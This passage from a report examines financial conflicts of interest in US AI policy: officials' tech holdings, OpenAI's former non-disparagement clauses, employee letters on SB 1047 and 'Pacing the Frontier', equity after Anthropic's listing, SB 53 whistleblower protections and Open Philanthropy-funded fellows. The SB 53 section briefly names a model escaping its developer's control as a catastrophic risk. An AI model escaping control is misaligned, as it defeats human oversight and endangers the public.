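The *Times* found that Sacks had kept hundreds of investments in technology companies. Sacks rejected the findings, and his spokeswoman said that he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. The claim that he lost money is plausible, since he had to sell assets in industries whose value was rising. Selling was also more expensive for him than for Michael, because special government employees cannot get certificates of divestiture.

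Sacks's many investments don't show that he chose any policy to make them more valuable. He could sincerely have believed in light regulation and fast growth, as many venture capitalists do. But such policies would tend to help many of the companies he had invested in, and the waivers let him work on those policies anyway.

### The Super Intelligence Force

After leaving his White House post, Sacks became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. In October 2026 Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* listed Clayton as its leader and Michael, OPM director Scott Kupor and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as its other members.

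Two of the four have faced questions about their investments, Michael over xAI and Kupor over his shares in a Tech Force partner. Michael has since threatened to use export controls, among other powers, against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. A ban on selling a model abroad could cost a lab far more than a lost Pentagon contract, so any stake in a lab or its competitors would matter more in his role now than it did in 2025. Nothing public indicates that Michael still owns shares in a frontier lab, though he may still have the Perplexity stock.

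### Holdings across the administration

ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, built a database of financial disclosures by Trump's appointees and found that 380 political appointees or their spouses owned shares in Nvidia or had another financial tie to it. More than 320 had ties to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and more than 240 had ties to Meta. The database covered more than 1,500 officials when ProPublica first published it and has grown since, so probably at most a quarter of them have a tie to Nvidia.

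These numbers may overstate the problem. Nvidia is the world's most valuable company, and many well-off people own some of its stock. An official with a few thousand dollars of stock counts the same as one with a few million, and the counts include officials whose work has nothing to do with AI. The same person can appear in all three counts. No matching figure exists for earlier administrations. But the counts cover only three listed companies, so they miss stakes in private labs, which are harder to sell and to value.

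Interior Secretary Doug Burgum's holdings are more worrying because of their size and his job. His investments in AI companies, mostly through a firm he co-founded, were worth between $18.1 million and $64.4 million, according to an analysis by Save Our Parks, a group that opposes his land policies. His department is offering federal land for data centres. Ethics lawyers told ProPublica that this appeared legal under the criminal statute, which sets a high burden of proof. But Painter and Cynthia Brown of CREW thought he should stay out of such decisions under the separate rules on the appearance of a conflict. The department said his investments did not drive his decisions. His predecessor, Deb Haaland, had no direct investments in companies the department regulated.

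Katie Miller, a podcaster married to White House deputy chief of staff Stephen Miller, acquired between $500,000 and $1 million of xAI stock in December 2025. Over the next nine months she posted more than 400 times about OpenAI and its products, almost always negatively, according to the Free Press Journal's *Podcaster Katie Miller Vilified ChatGPT For Nine Months*, which cited the *Washington Post*. She denied that anyone paid her to post. Section 208 treats her shares as her husband's, so he must stay out of matters that would directly affect xAI's finances, but it does not restrict what she says about xAI's rivals.

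### Why private shares are harder to police

Anyone can look up what listed shares cost when an official bought them and what they were worth afterwards. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX stock at its flotation in June 2026. He used an ordinary online brokerage, according to an Army statement in *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026). The purchase still raised a conflict-of-interest question, because SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, does billions of dollars of business with the Defense Department.

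Nobody outside the deal can check whether Michael's xAI shares sold for a fair price. Senior officials have to report most share sales within 45 days, but the form requires a value range but not the buyer's name or the number of shares. A company or investor who wanted a favour could overpay for an official's private shares, and the report would look the same as one for a fair sale. Nothing suggests that this happened with Michael. Publishing the buyer and the price per share would make such an overpayment much easier to spot.

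Private shares are also hard to sell. Albergotti (2024) explained in *Ethics rules pose obstacles to Trump's Silicon Valley backers joining government* that start-ups sometimes forbid employees and investors to resell their stock, and that venture funds can face tight limits on their operations if an important partner leaves. He argued for more leeway in complicated cases, because otherwise the same people would advise the government informally with less scrutiny. That risk is real, but some of these sales are evidently easier than they look. Ian Hogarth sold his private AI shares when he chaired the British taskforce, and Michael sold his within about three weeks of receiving the certificate.

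Officials can also hold a stake in a lab through a fund, whose managers can buy the lab's shares without asking investors. Section 208 covers only interests that an official knows about. An official who never sees an up-to-date list of the fund's holdings may therefore have a conflict without knowing to stay out of decisions about the lab.

### Officials' stakes and employees' unvested stock

A lab employee can have as much money at stake as a senior official. An OpenAI employee with four years of stock awards left to vest, at the company's 2025 average, would have about $6 million at stake, which is within the range of Michael's sale. That stock could also be most of what the employee owns, whereas Michael had dozens of other investments.

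Employees have a reason not to upset the company because they must stay until their stock vests. An official who owns shares outright doesn't risk losing them by annoying the company's managers, but can choose when to sell and may know about a government decision before other investors do.

In early 2025, Amanda Scales was chief of staff at the Office of Personnel Management while on unpaid leave from xAI, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

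Michael's ethics agreement was stricter about most of his unvested stock than the Tech Force is about its managers' awards. For several start-ups, he had to give up any unvested stock unless the company accelerated vesting before he took office. If it did, he had to stay out of contracts and other specific matters involving that company for two years. Perplexity was an exception, because it could either buy back his unvested stock for no more than he had paid or let him keep it. It could therefore do a future Pentagon official a valuable favour by not buying the stock back.

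The largest difference between these officials and ordinary researchers is the officials' power to affect the company's value, though a single contract usually adds little to a stake. A $10 million stake in a company worth $230 billion is about 0.004% of it, so even if a $200 million Pentagon award added its full amount to xAI's value, the stake would gain less than $9,000. Taking part in the award could still be a crime, because Section 208 sets no minimum for private shares. The money seems more likely to influence an official when a decision could change what investors think of the whole company. A 10% rise in xAI's value would add $1 million to the same stake, and officials who can restrict a rival's exports or declare it a security risk are much more likely to cause such a rise than an ordinary researcher is.

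## Lab employees who speak publicly about regulation

People who leave a company normally keep their vested stock. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose theirs if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Lawmakers often listen to lab staff when considering new rules, so it matters what those staff have signed and what they would lose by speaking.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

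On 17 May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which Piper described as "likely worth millions of dollars" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

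OpenAI used its separation letter to pressure departing employees to promise silence. To keep their vested "units", as the company called its equity, they had to sign a release of legal claims within 60 days, and the release came with that promise. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised soon afterwards. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his post, in which he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day demand, according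 to a later Vox article quoted by Hasnain. Vox also found Altman's signature on company documents from April 2023 that set out the power to take equity back.

Executives sign many documents, so the signatures don't prove that either man had read the clause. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, nevertheless accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration supporting a brief by former staff in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). He had first-hand knowledge, but by then he also worked for a rival, Anthropic.

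Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022, resigned in 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. This put at risk equity that TIME valued at about $2 million and that he thought was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise the company later, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so his refusal protected his right to give opinions but not to reveal secrets.

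OpenAI changed the terms within a week of the first report. On 23 May it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo therefore should not have lost his equity, although he could not have known that when he quit. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from future exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the company had also promised not to criticise them. Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in force.

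### The "Right to Warn" letter

Less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees published an open letter asking all advanced AI companies for more than OpenAI had conceded. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, made four requests:

1. Companies should not forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
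2. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They should let staff raise such concerns in public too, as long as trade secrets stay protected.
4. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request goes furthest, because almost every technology company treats releasing confidential information as grounds for dismissal. The signatories accepted that staff should use an anonymous channel first if an adequate one existed, but until then they wanted staff to remain free to go public. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

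Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously. The only current employee of a lab who signed by name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. This fits the letter's claim that some signatories feared retaliation, though people may withhold their names for other reasons, such as avoiding press attention.

### Backing a bill that employers opposed

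California's SB 1047 was a more specific proposal for lab employees to support or oppose. The bill would have required developers to publish safety plans for models that cost at least $100 million to train. It would also have protected employees who told the state's attorney general about an unreasonable risk of severe harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The Markup (2024) noted that the companies said little about the whistleblower provisions, even in lengthy letters to lawmakers.

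In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom and legislative leaders that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's lobbying. They argued that the bill would mostly require companies to keep voluntary promises they had already made, with consequences for breaking them. Saunders had been on OpenAI's technical staff. Both men had left the company, so it could no longer fire them, and it had already given up its claim on their equity.

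Current lab employees had more to lose. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reports that around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly backed the bill on 9 September 2024. They said it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*, citing the San Francisco Standard, counted 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for a company that opposed the bill.

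Some of the other signatories took little or no risk with their employer. Anthropic had concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, so Chris Olah, one of its co-founders, was not defying the company by signing. xAI's head of legal was not defying the company either, because Musk, its owner, supported the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 later that month despite the letter supporting it. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The legislature passed a narrower law, SB 53, the following year.

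### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a much larger group of employees asked the US government to support "an international effort" to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison.

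The company breakdown below comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on launch day. The SB 1047 figures include only current employees of companies that opposed the bill.

| Company | Signed for SB 1047 | Company's position on SB 1047 | Signed "Pacing the Frontier" | Company's position on "Pacing the Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No count published | Benefits probably outweighed costs | 533 | Endorsed |
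| OpenAI | 15 | Opposed | 330 | Endorsed |
| Google, including DeepMind | 19 | Opposed | 191 | No endorsement reported |
| Meta | 3 | Opposed | 62 | No endorsement reported |

The remaining 18 signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" worked elsewhere, for example at the AI company Thinking Machines. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent. He also reproduced an estimate that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed by that evening. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn.

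Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Altman told reporters the next day that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic researcher who signed was publicly agreeing with the head of the company. That researcher may have been sincere, but a signature can't show whether they would have said so publicly if they had thought Amodei was wrong.

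Thirty-seven people backed SB 1047 against their employers' wishes, when a decision on the bill was due within weeks. It would have imposed legal duties on their own companies. The number is small, but their support is much better evidence of independence from an employer than the 863 signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Independent employees can still be wrong, and some of the 37 may have worked on safety and stood to gain influence if the law required more of it. A statement against the speaker's interest usually deserves extra weight, though how much is debatable.

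"Pacing the Frontier" was also easier for companies to support because its request would apply to all of them. Its signatories said that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An international agreement could relieve that pressure without giving an advantage to a rival, whereas a request that OpenAI stop training its next model would have set OpenAI back considerably. State lawmakers have made a more direct demand of the companies, in a call published by the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, the California legislator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. They want the labs to negotiate a pacing agreement among themselves immediately, with outside verification, while governments catch up. Employees who publicly joined that call would be putting more pressure on their own companies.

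The signatories from Google and Meta may have shown a little more independence, since neither company seems to have endorsed the statement. But senior people at both signed it, including Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, which must have made it safer for junior staff to sign. Across all the companies, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, still signed anonymously.

Some signatories' published comments are more informative than their signatures. Micah Carroll, who works on AI misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Dean Ball, the former White House adviser now at OpenAI, said he did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for one would be negligent. Both had signed the same cautious text. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit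 that campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that the text was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz agreed to some extent, but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. Legislators who want to know what lab staff think would learn more by asking them individually than by counting signatures.

### People who left in order to speak

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He also said Google had acted very responsibly, so his departure reflected the limits of speaking as an employee, not a complaint about the company. He was 75 and famous, so he could leave more easily than most researchers.

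Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready the company and the world were for advanced AI, left in October 2024 after six years there. He wanted fewer restrictions on what he published, and he wanted to be less biased, because he thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. When he announced his departure, he disclosed that OpenAI had offered his next project funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

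Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. He quit in early September, before his equity vested, and warned that AI could kill all humans, NDTV reported. How much he gave up is not public. Anthropic's IPO was about ten weeks away, so leaving then was unusually expensive. Giving up that money is good evidence that he believed his warning, but much weaker evidence that the warning is correct, which has to be judged by his reasons.

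Former employees can still have conflicts of interest, because many go on to work for a competitor. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling highly capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic, and signed both the SB 1047 letter and "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic benefits if people think OpenAI is careless about safety. But Leike criticized OpenAI before he took the job, and he may have chosen the company whose approach he preferred.

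Kokotajlo estimated in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left within several months. If his estimate was about right, such departures may make the current staff look more satisfied than before, because the strongest critics have gone. They also leave fewer people inside the company to notice and report new problems.

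On 5 October 2026 the New York City Council heard from current and recently departed lab employees at a hearing on AI risk, KSAT reported. A hearing has an advantage over an open letter because legislators can ask follow-up questions. They could ask each witness who employs them now, how much company stock they hold, whether their employer approved the testimony, and whether any agreement limits their answers. A current employee who testifies with the company's approval may know more about the newest models than a former employee, but may also be giving the company's position.

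### What a stock market listing changes

Until a lab goes public, its employees can usually sell vested stock only when the lab organises a sale, and the lab decides who may take part. This gives even former staff a reason to stay on good terms with the lab.

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, with about $700,000 of shares that he could not sell until the company had gone public and a waiting period had passed. *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that Ho had publicly called the frontier labs overvalued and advised former colleagues to sell when they could. His own shares would lose value if investors believed him. But he had also just started a company selling training data for the kind of work he said current models did badly, so he would benefit if the labs believed him about the models.

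OpenAI was still private when Ho left, and it does not appear to have listed by late November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They opened at $111.50 and finished the day 17.1% above the sale price of $83, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. They closed at $88.30 the next day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). By the following Tuesday they had fallen as low as $80.01, according to the German market report *Anthropic Aktie*.

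Suppose an employee had 20,000 vested shares when the company listed. Under the 10% limit, they could sell 2,000 on the first day. The remaining 18,000 were worth about $1.75 million at that day's close and $1.44 million at Tuesday's low, a loss of roughly $310,000 in three trading days. A new law that alarmed investors could cause a similar loss, so the employee still has a financial reason to oppose it, even though their shares can't be cancelled and they would keep them if they resigned.

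That reason weakens as people sell their shares. Anthropic is lifting the restrictions on existing shareholders in stages, starting with up to 303 million shares on 15 December. The largest release, of about 3 billion shares, comes after the company's results for the first quarter of 2027, or on 17 May at the latest. The seven co-founders cannot sell most of their stock for a year, although Amodei sold about $280 million of his in the flotation. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*, the restrictions also cover former employees, so people who left before the listing to criticise the company may still be unable to sell most of their vested shares, which leaves them with a financial interest in its success.

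An employee who sells all their vested shares and puts the money in a broad index fund has much less to lose by criticising Anthropic than one who has sold nothing. Both would still forfeit any unvested stock if they left or the company dismissed them. The listing may even increase the pressure to stay, because unvested shares now have a market price that employees can check every day.

Because employees must schedule most share sales in advance, someone who discovers a serious safety problem cannot quickly sell their shares before revealing it, and doing so could be insider trading anyway. Whistleblowers may therefore have to publish information that reduces the value of their own savings. A public listing does, however, bring employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a federal law that protects staff of public companies who report suspected securities fraud. The act would help someone who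 thinks the company misled investors about a model's safety, but not someone who thinks the company described a dangerous model accurately and released it anyway.

### Legal protection for employees who report risks

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, addresses part of the gap that the "Right to Warn" signatories identified. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. Developers may not use a contract, including one like OpenAI's old agreement, to prevent these employees from making either kind of report.

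The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief their directors and officers every quarter. An employee who sues over retaliation must show that the report contributed to the company's action. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

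The first of three important limits on the protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson or data-centre engineer who came across evidence of such a risk would have to rely on general whistleblower law, which in California mainly protects reports of law-breaking. Contractors do not qualify either, although labs use outside testers.

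The danger must also be very large. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or escaping its developer's control. An employee's concern about discrimination or a chatbot's effect on teenagers would normally fall outside this definition.

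The law protects reports only to the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with the power to deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to journalists, the public, independent experts or a city council, so it does not meet the request to let staff publish confidential information as a last resort.

It also does not protect general opinions, such as the view that AI development should slow down. Other California laws forbid employers from controlling or punishing their workers' political activity, which probably includes signing a letter in favour of a bill. Those laws might not help staff in other states, or Google DeepMind researchers in London.

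A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors, whatever their role, when they report an AI security vulnerability, a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to Congress, regulators or their own managers. Someone fired for reporting could seek reinstatement and double back pay, and companies could not make staff sign these rights away. Congress does not appear to have passed the bill by late November 2026.

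Even the federal bill would protect people only from retaliation. Employees who resign because they disagree with their company, as Coxon did, forfeit their unvested stock under the ordinary terms of the award, and neither law would entitle them to it.

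## Government advisers and evaluators funded by money tied to AI companies

Many people who advise the US government on AI, or test models from outside government, have never worked for a lab and own no shares in one. Universities, think tanks and non-profits pay their salaries, but some of that money comes from people who invested in AI companies or became rich working for them. The most disputed case involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who invested in Anthropic in 2021. His philanthropic organisation funds research groups and fellowships whose staff have worked on AI policy in Congress, federal agencies and the White House. Critics think this gives AI companies hidden influence over the government. The funder and the fellowship managers deny any commercial motive and say the government badly needed the expertise.

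### How an outside organisation can pay a government worker

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 (IPA) lets universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits lend employees to federal agencies. Companies do not qualify, so OpenAI could not use the act to lend a researcher to CAISI, but a university that takes money from OpenAI's investors could.

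An assignment can last two years, and the agency can extend it by two more, according to OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act*. The person must already have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days. The two organisations sign an agreement that includes who pays, and the agency may cover all, some or none of the cost. Some people receive a temporary federal appointment and salary. Others go "on detail", which means they stay on their home organisation's payroll. The statute allows a detail "with or without reimbursement" by the agency, according to GovInfo's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees*. That permission is presumably why the home organisation's salary does not break section 209, the ban on outside pay for government work, which otherwise still applies to people on detail.

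Under section 208, the criminal conflict-of-interest statute, a Georgetown professor on detail to a federal agency must stay out of particular matters that would affect Georgetown's finances, but not those that would affect only Georgetown's donors. If one of those donors owns part of an AI company, the professor can lawfully work on rules that would make the donor richer.

Nobody knows how many people work for the government under these agreements. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022), a review by Congress's audit office, examined four agencies that seemed likely to use the programme often. Outside participants made up less than 1% of each agency's civilian workforce. The agencies checked candidates for conflicts of interest, but OPM lacked complete government-wide data and rejected the auditors' recommendation to collect it.

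Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, joined the US AI Safety Institute in April 2024, on the same day as Paul Christiano. Congress had given the institute no budget of its own, and it ran on what Reich called "couch change" from the Commerce Department. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Reich (2025) joked that one of his chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing, since Stanford had loaned him during his sabbatical. He also found it "rather strange" that American law lets outside organisations pay for full-time federal employees.

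Reich once sat on the board of GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Moskovitz's organisation grew out of. Nothing in his account suggests that Moskovitz's money paid for his time at the institute. His case shows why an agency with little money would find these loans attractive, even if it did not care about a donor's agenda.

### Ben Buchanan's post in the White House

Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Moskovitz's organisation funded almost entirely. He served in senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022. There he used the IPA to hire Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. The details come from government records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

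Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost, unlike in Reich's case. The records support the claim that Matheny brought in a colleague from a think tank with a single dominant donor, but they are evidence against any claim that the donor was paying Buchanan's White House salary.

Buchanan helped design the restrictions on advanced chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep such restrictions. The *Examiner* reported that some people considered the arrangement a conflict of interest, but noted that these ties don't prove that CSET or its donors dictated anyone's opinions. The suspicion is also weaker because CSET researchers were already arguing for controls on chip technology in 2020, before Anthropic existed, and many national security officials with no connection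 to Moskovitz wanted them too.

Buchanan told the *Examiner* that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to the President and senior White House staff. He pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, were the main funders of Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from their fortune, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

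Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic were personal as well as financial. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario, the chief executive. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic.

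These connections became a public controversy in October 2023, when Politico published Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Moskovitz told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns would go back into his philanthropy. Open Philanthropy spokesman Mike Levine said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic, and called the idea that the group, its funders or its grantees were after money "misguided".

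In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake, then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the *Examiner*. This largely answers the charge that he stood to profit personally. But a charity that holds Anthropic shares has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so the transfer moved the financial interest to the charity. Selling the shares would end that interest, but there seems to be no public record of whether the charity has sold any.

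### Grants to think tanks and fellowships

The table lists the main payments in the dispute, as reported by Bordelon and the *Washington Examiner*. The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays them while they work in government or at think tanks. RAND is a large research organisation that advises the government. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

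| Year | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, then a non-profit | $30 million |
| 2019 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $55 million |
| 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $42 million |
| 2021 | Moskovitz and other investors | Anthropic | $124 million |
| 2022 | Open Philanthropy | First Horizon fellows | Nearly $3 million |
| 2023 | Open Philanthropy | RAND, for AI and biosecurity | $15.5 million |
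| 2023 | Good Ventures | Horizon | $11.8 million |

The grants are undisputed, but people disagree about what influence they had. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, feared that they would push Congress towards rules about distant catastrophes without members knowing who was behind the advice. He told Bordelon, "It's all kind of hidden."

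CSET replied that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations. RAND said that it had strict rules against influence by funders. But by then Matheny was RAND's chief executive, and in 2023 he also joined the trust that can elect most of Anthropic's board. RAND said that it had reviewed this role for conflicts and that he had no financial stake in the company. He left the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

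In April 2023, the same month as a $5.5 million grant to RAND for AI research, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott sent several people a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients not to post the document or name its author on the public internet. A RAND spokesman said he asked this because the proposal wasn't final, and that the grants did not affect RAND's recommendations. That may well be true, but sharing an unfinished plan with congressional staffers while keeping it from the public invites suspicion.

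Horizon's independence is harder to judge. Its founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, before Horizon could pay fellows itself. Levine said that even then Open Philanthropy played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk. Yet an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider people who shared the funder's interest in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". The document also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. So the programme advertised for people interested in the funder's subject, though it may not have tested their beliefs.

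### Horizon fellows in Congress and the agencies

In 2023 Horizon fellows worked on AI or biosecurity for three of the senators leading work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. A fourth fellow had come to Congress directly from OpenAI and worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon has since placed fellows in nine Republican and six Democratic congressional offices, the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House.

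Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said fellows should not draft laws or educate lawmakers on subjects in which their funders have a stake. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. Section 208 does not apply to this arrangement because it does not cover congressional staff.

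Horizon says the host office decides what a fellow does. Heinrich's office said his fellow always worked under senior staff, and Young's said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was working on the licensing plan. Even though the host office has the final say, a junior expert who writes the first draft can still influence a busy senator.

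According to Horizon's profiles of its fellows, one supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researched them at the Commerce Department. Both were later offered further work in government. Senator Jim Banks, who also had a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. His office did not answer when the *Examiner* asked whether the fellow had helped write it.

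Someone close to Horizon told the newspaper that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism. Some have published essays opposing heavy AI regulation or disputing predictions of an AI apocalypse, which a tightly controlled lobbying operation would probably not allow. Horizon also wants its fellows to stay in government. It told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that paying them too much would attract people who would not accept a government salary afterwards.

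In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz asked several federal agencies for information about staff they had borrowed under the IPA. His letter to the Commerce Secretary, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), cited a news report that Moskovitz was paying for AI staff at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. It also cited reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had funded posts in the White House science office. Cruz went further than other critics, concluding that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside" for anti-competitive ends.

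Asking for a list of borrowed staff was reasonable because OPM could not produce one. His conclusion goes well beyond his evidence. Moskovitz was an outside investor in Anthropic and did not run it, and the letter contained no example of a fellow making a decision in a company's favour.

### Whether the network helped Anthropic

The claim that this was industry influence depends on whether the policies helped the companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, thought licensing would help OpenAI and Anthropic because few other companies could comply. Levine disagreed, arguing that rules for the most advanced models would impose costs on the richest companies and exempt smaller developers with less dangerous systems.

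Both effects are possible, and the details of a licensing law would decide which was larger. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Matheny and Alstott, whose employer had just received Open Philanthropy's money, were recommending it at the time. Their disagreement with Clark complicates the critics' argument that the network existed to serve Anthropic's commercial interests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did support licensing.

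More likely, Open Philanthropy funded people who already shared its fear of catastrophic AI risk. Such funding still influences policy. Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in a 2024 blog post quoted by the Chronicle of Philanthropy that without its grantees, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act". A citizen who thinks the fear of catastrophe is exaggerated has good reason to object to that influence even if nobody made money from it, and recusal and divestment would not address that objection.

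Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder, said he hoped the government would one day have enough experts of its own to make such fellowships unnecessary. Until then, a congressional office that refuses a funded fellow may have to rely more on company lobbyists.

### Political money and appointments on the other side

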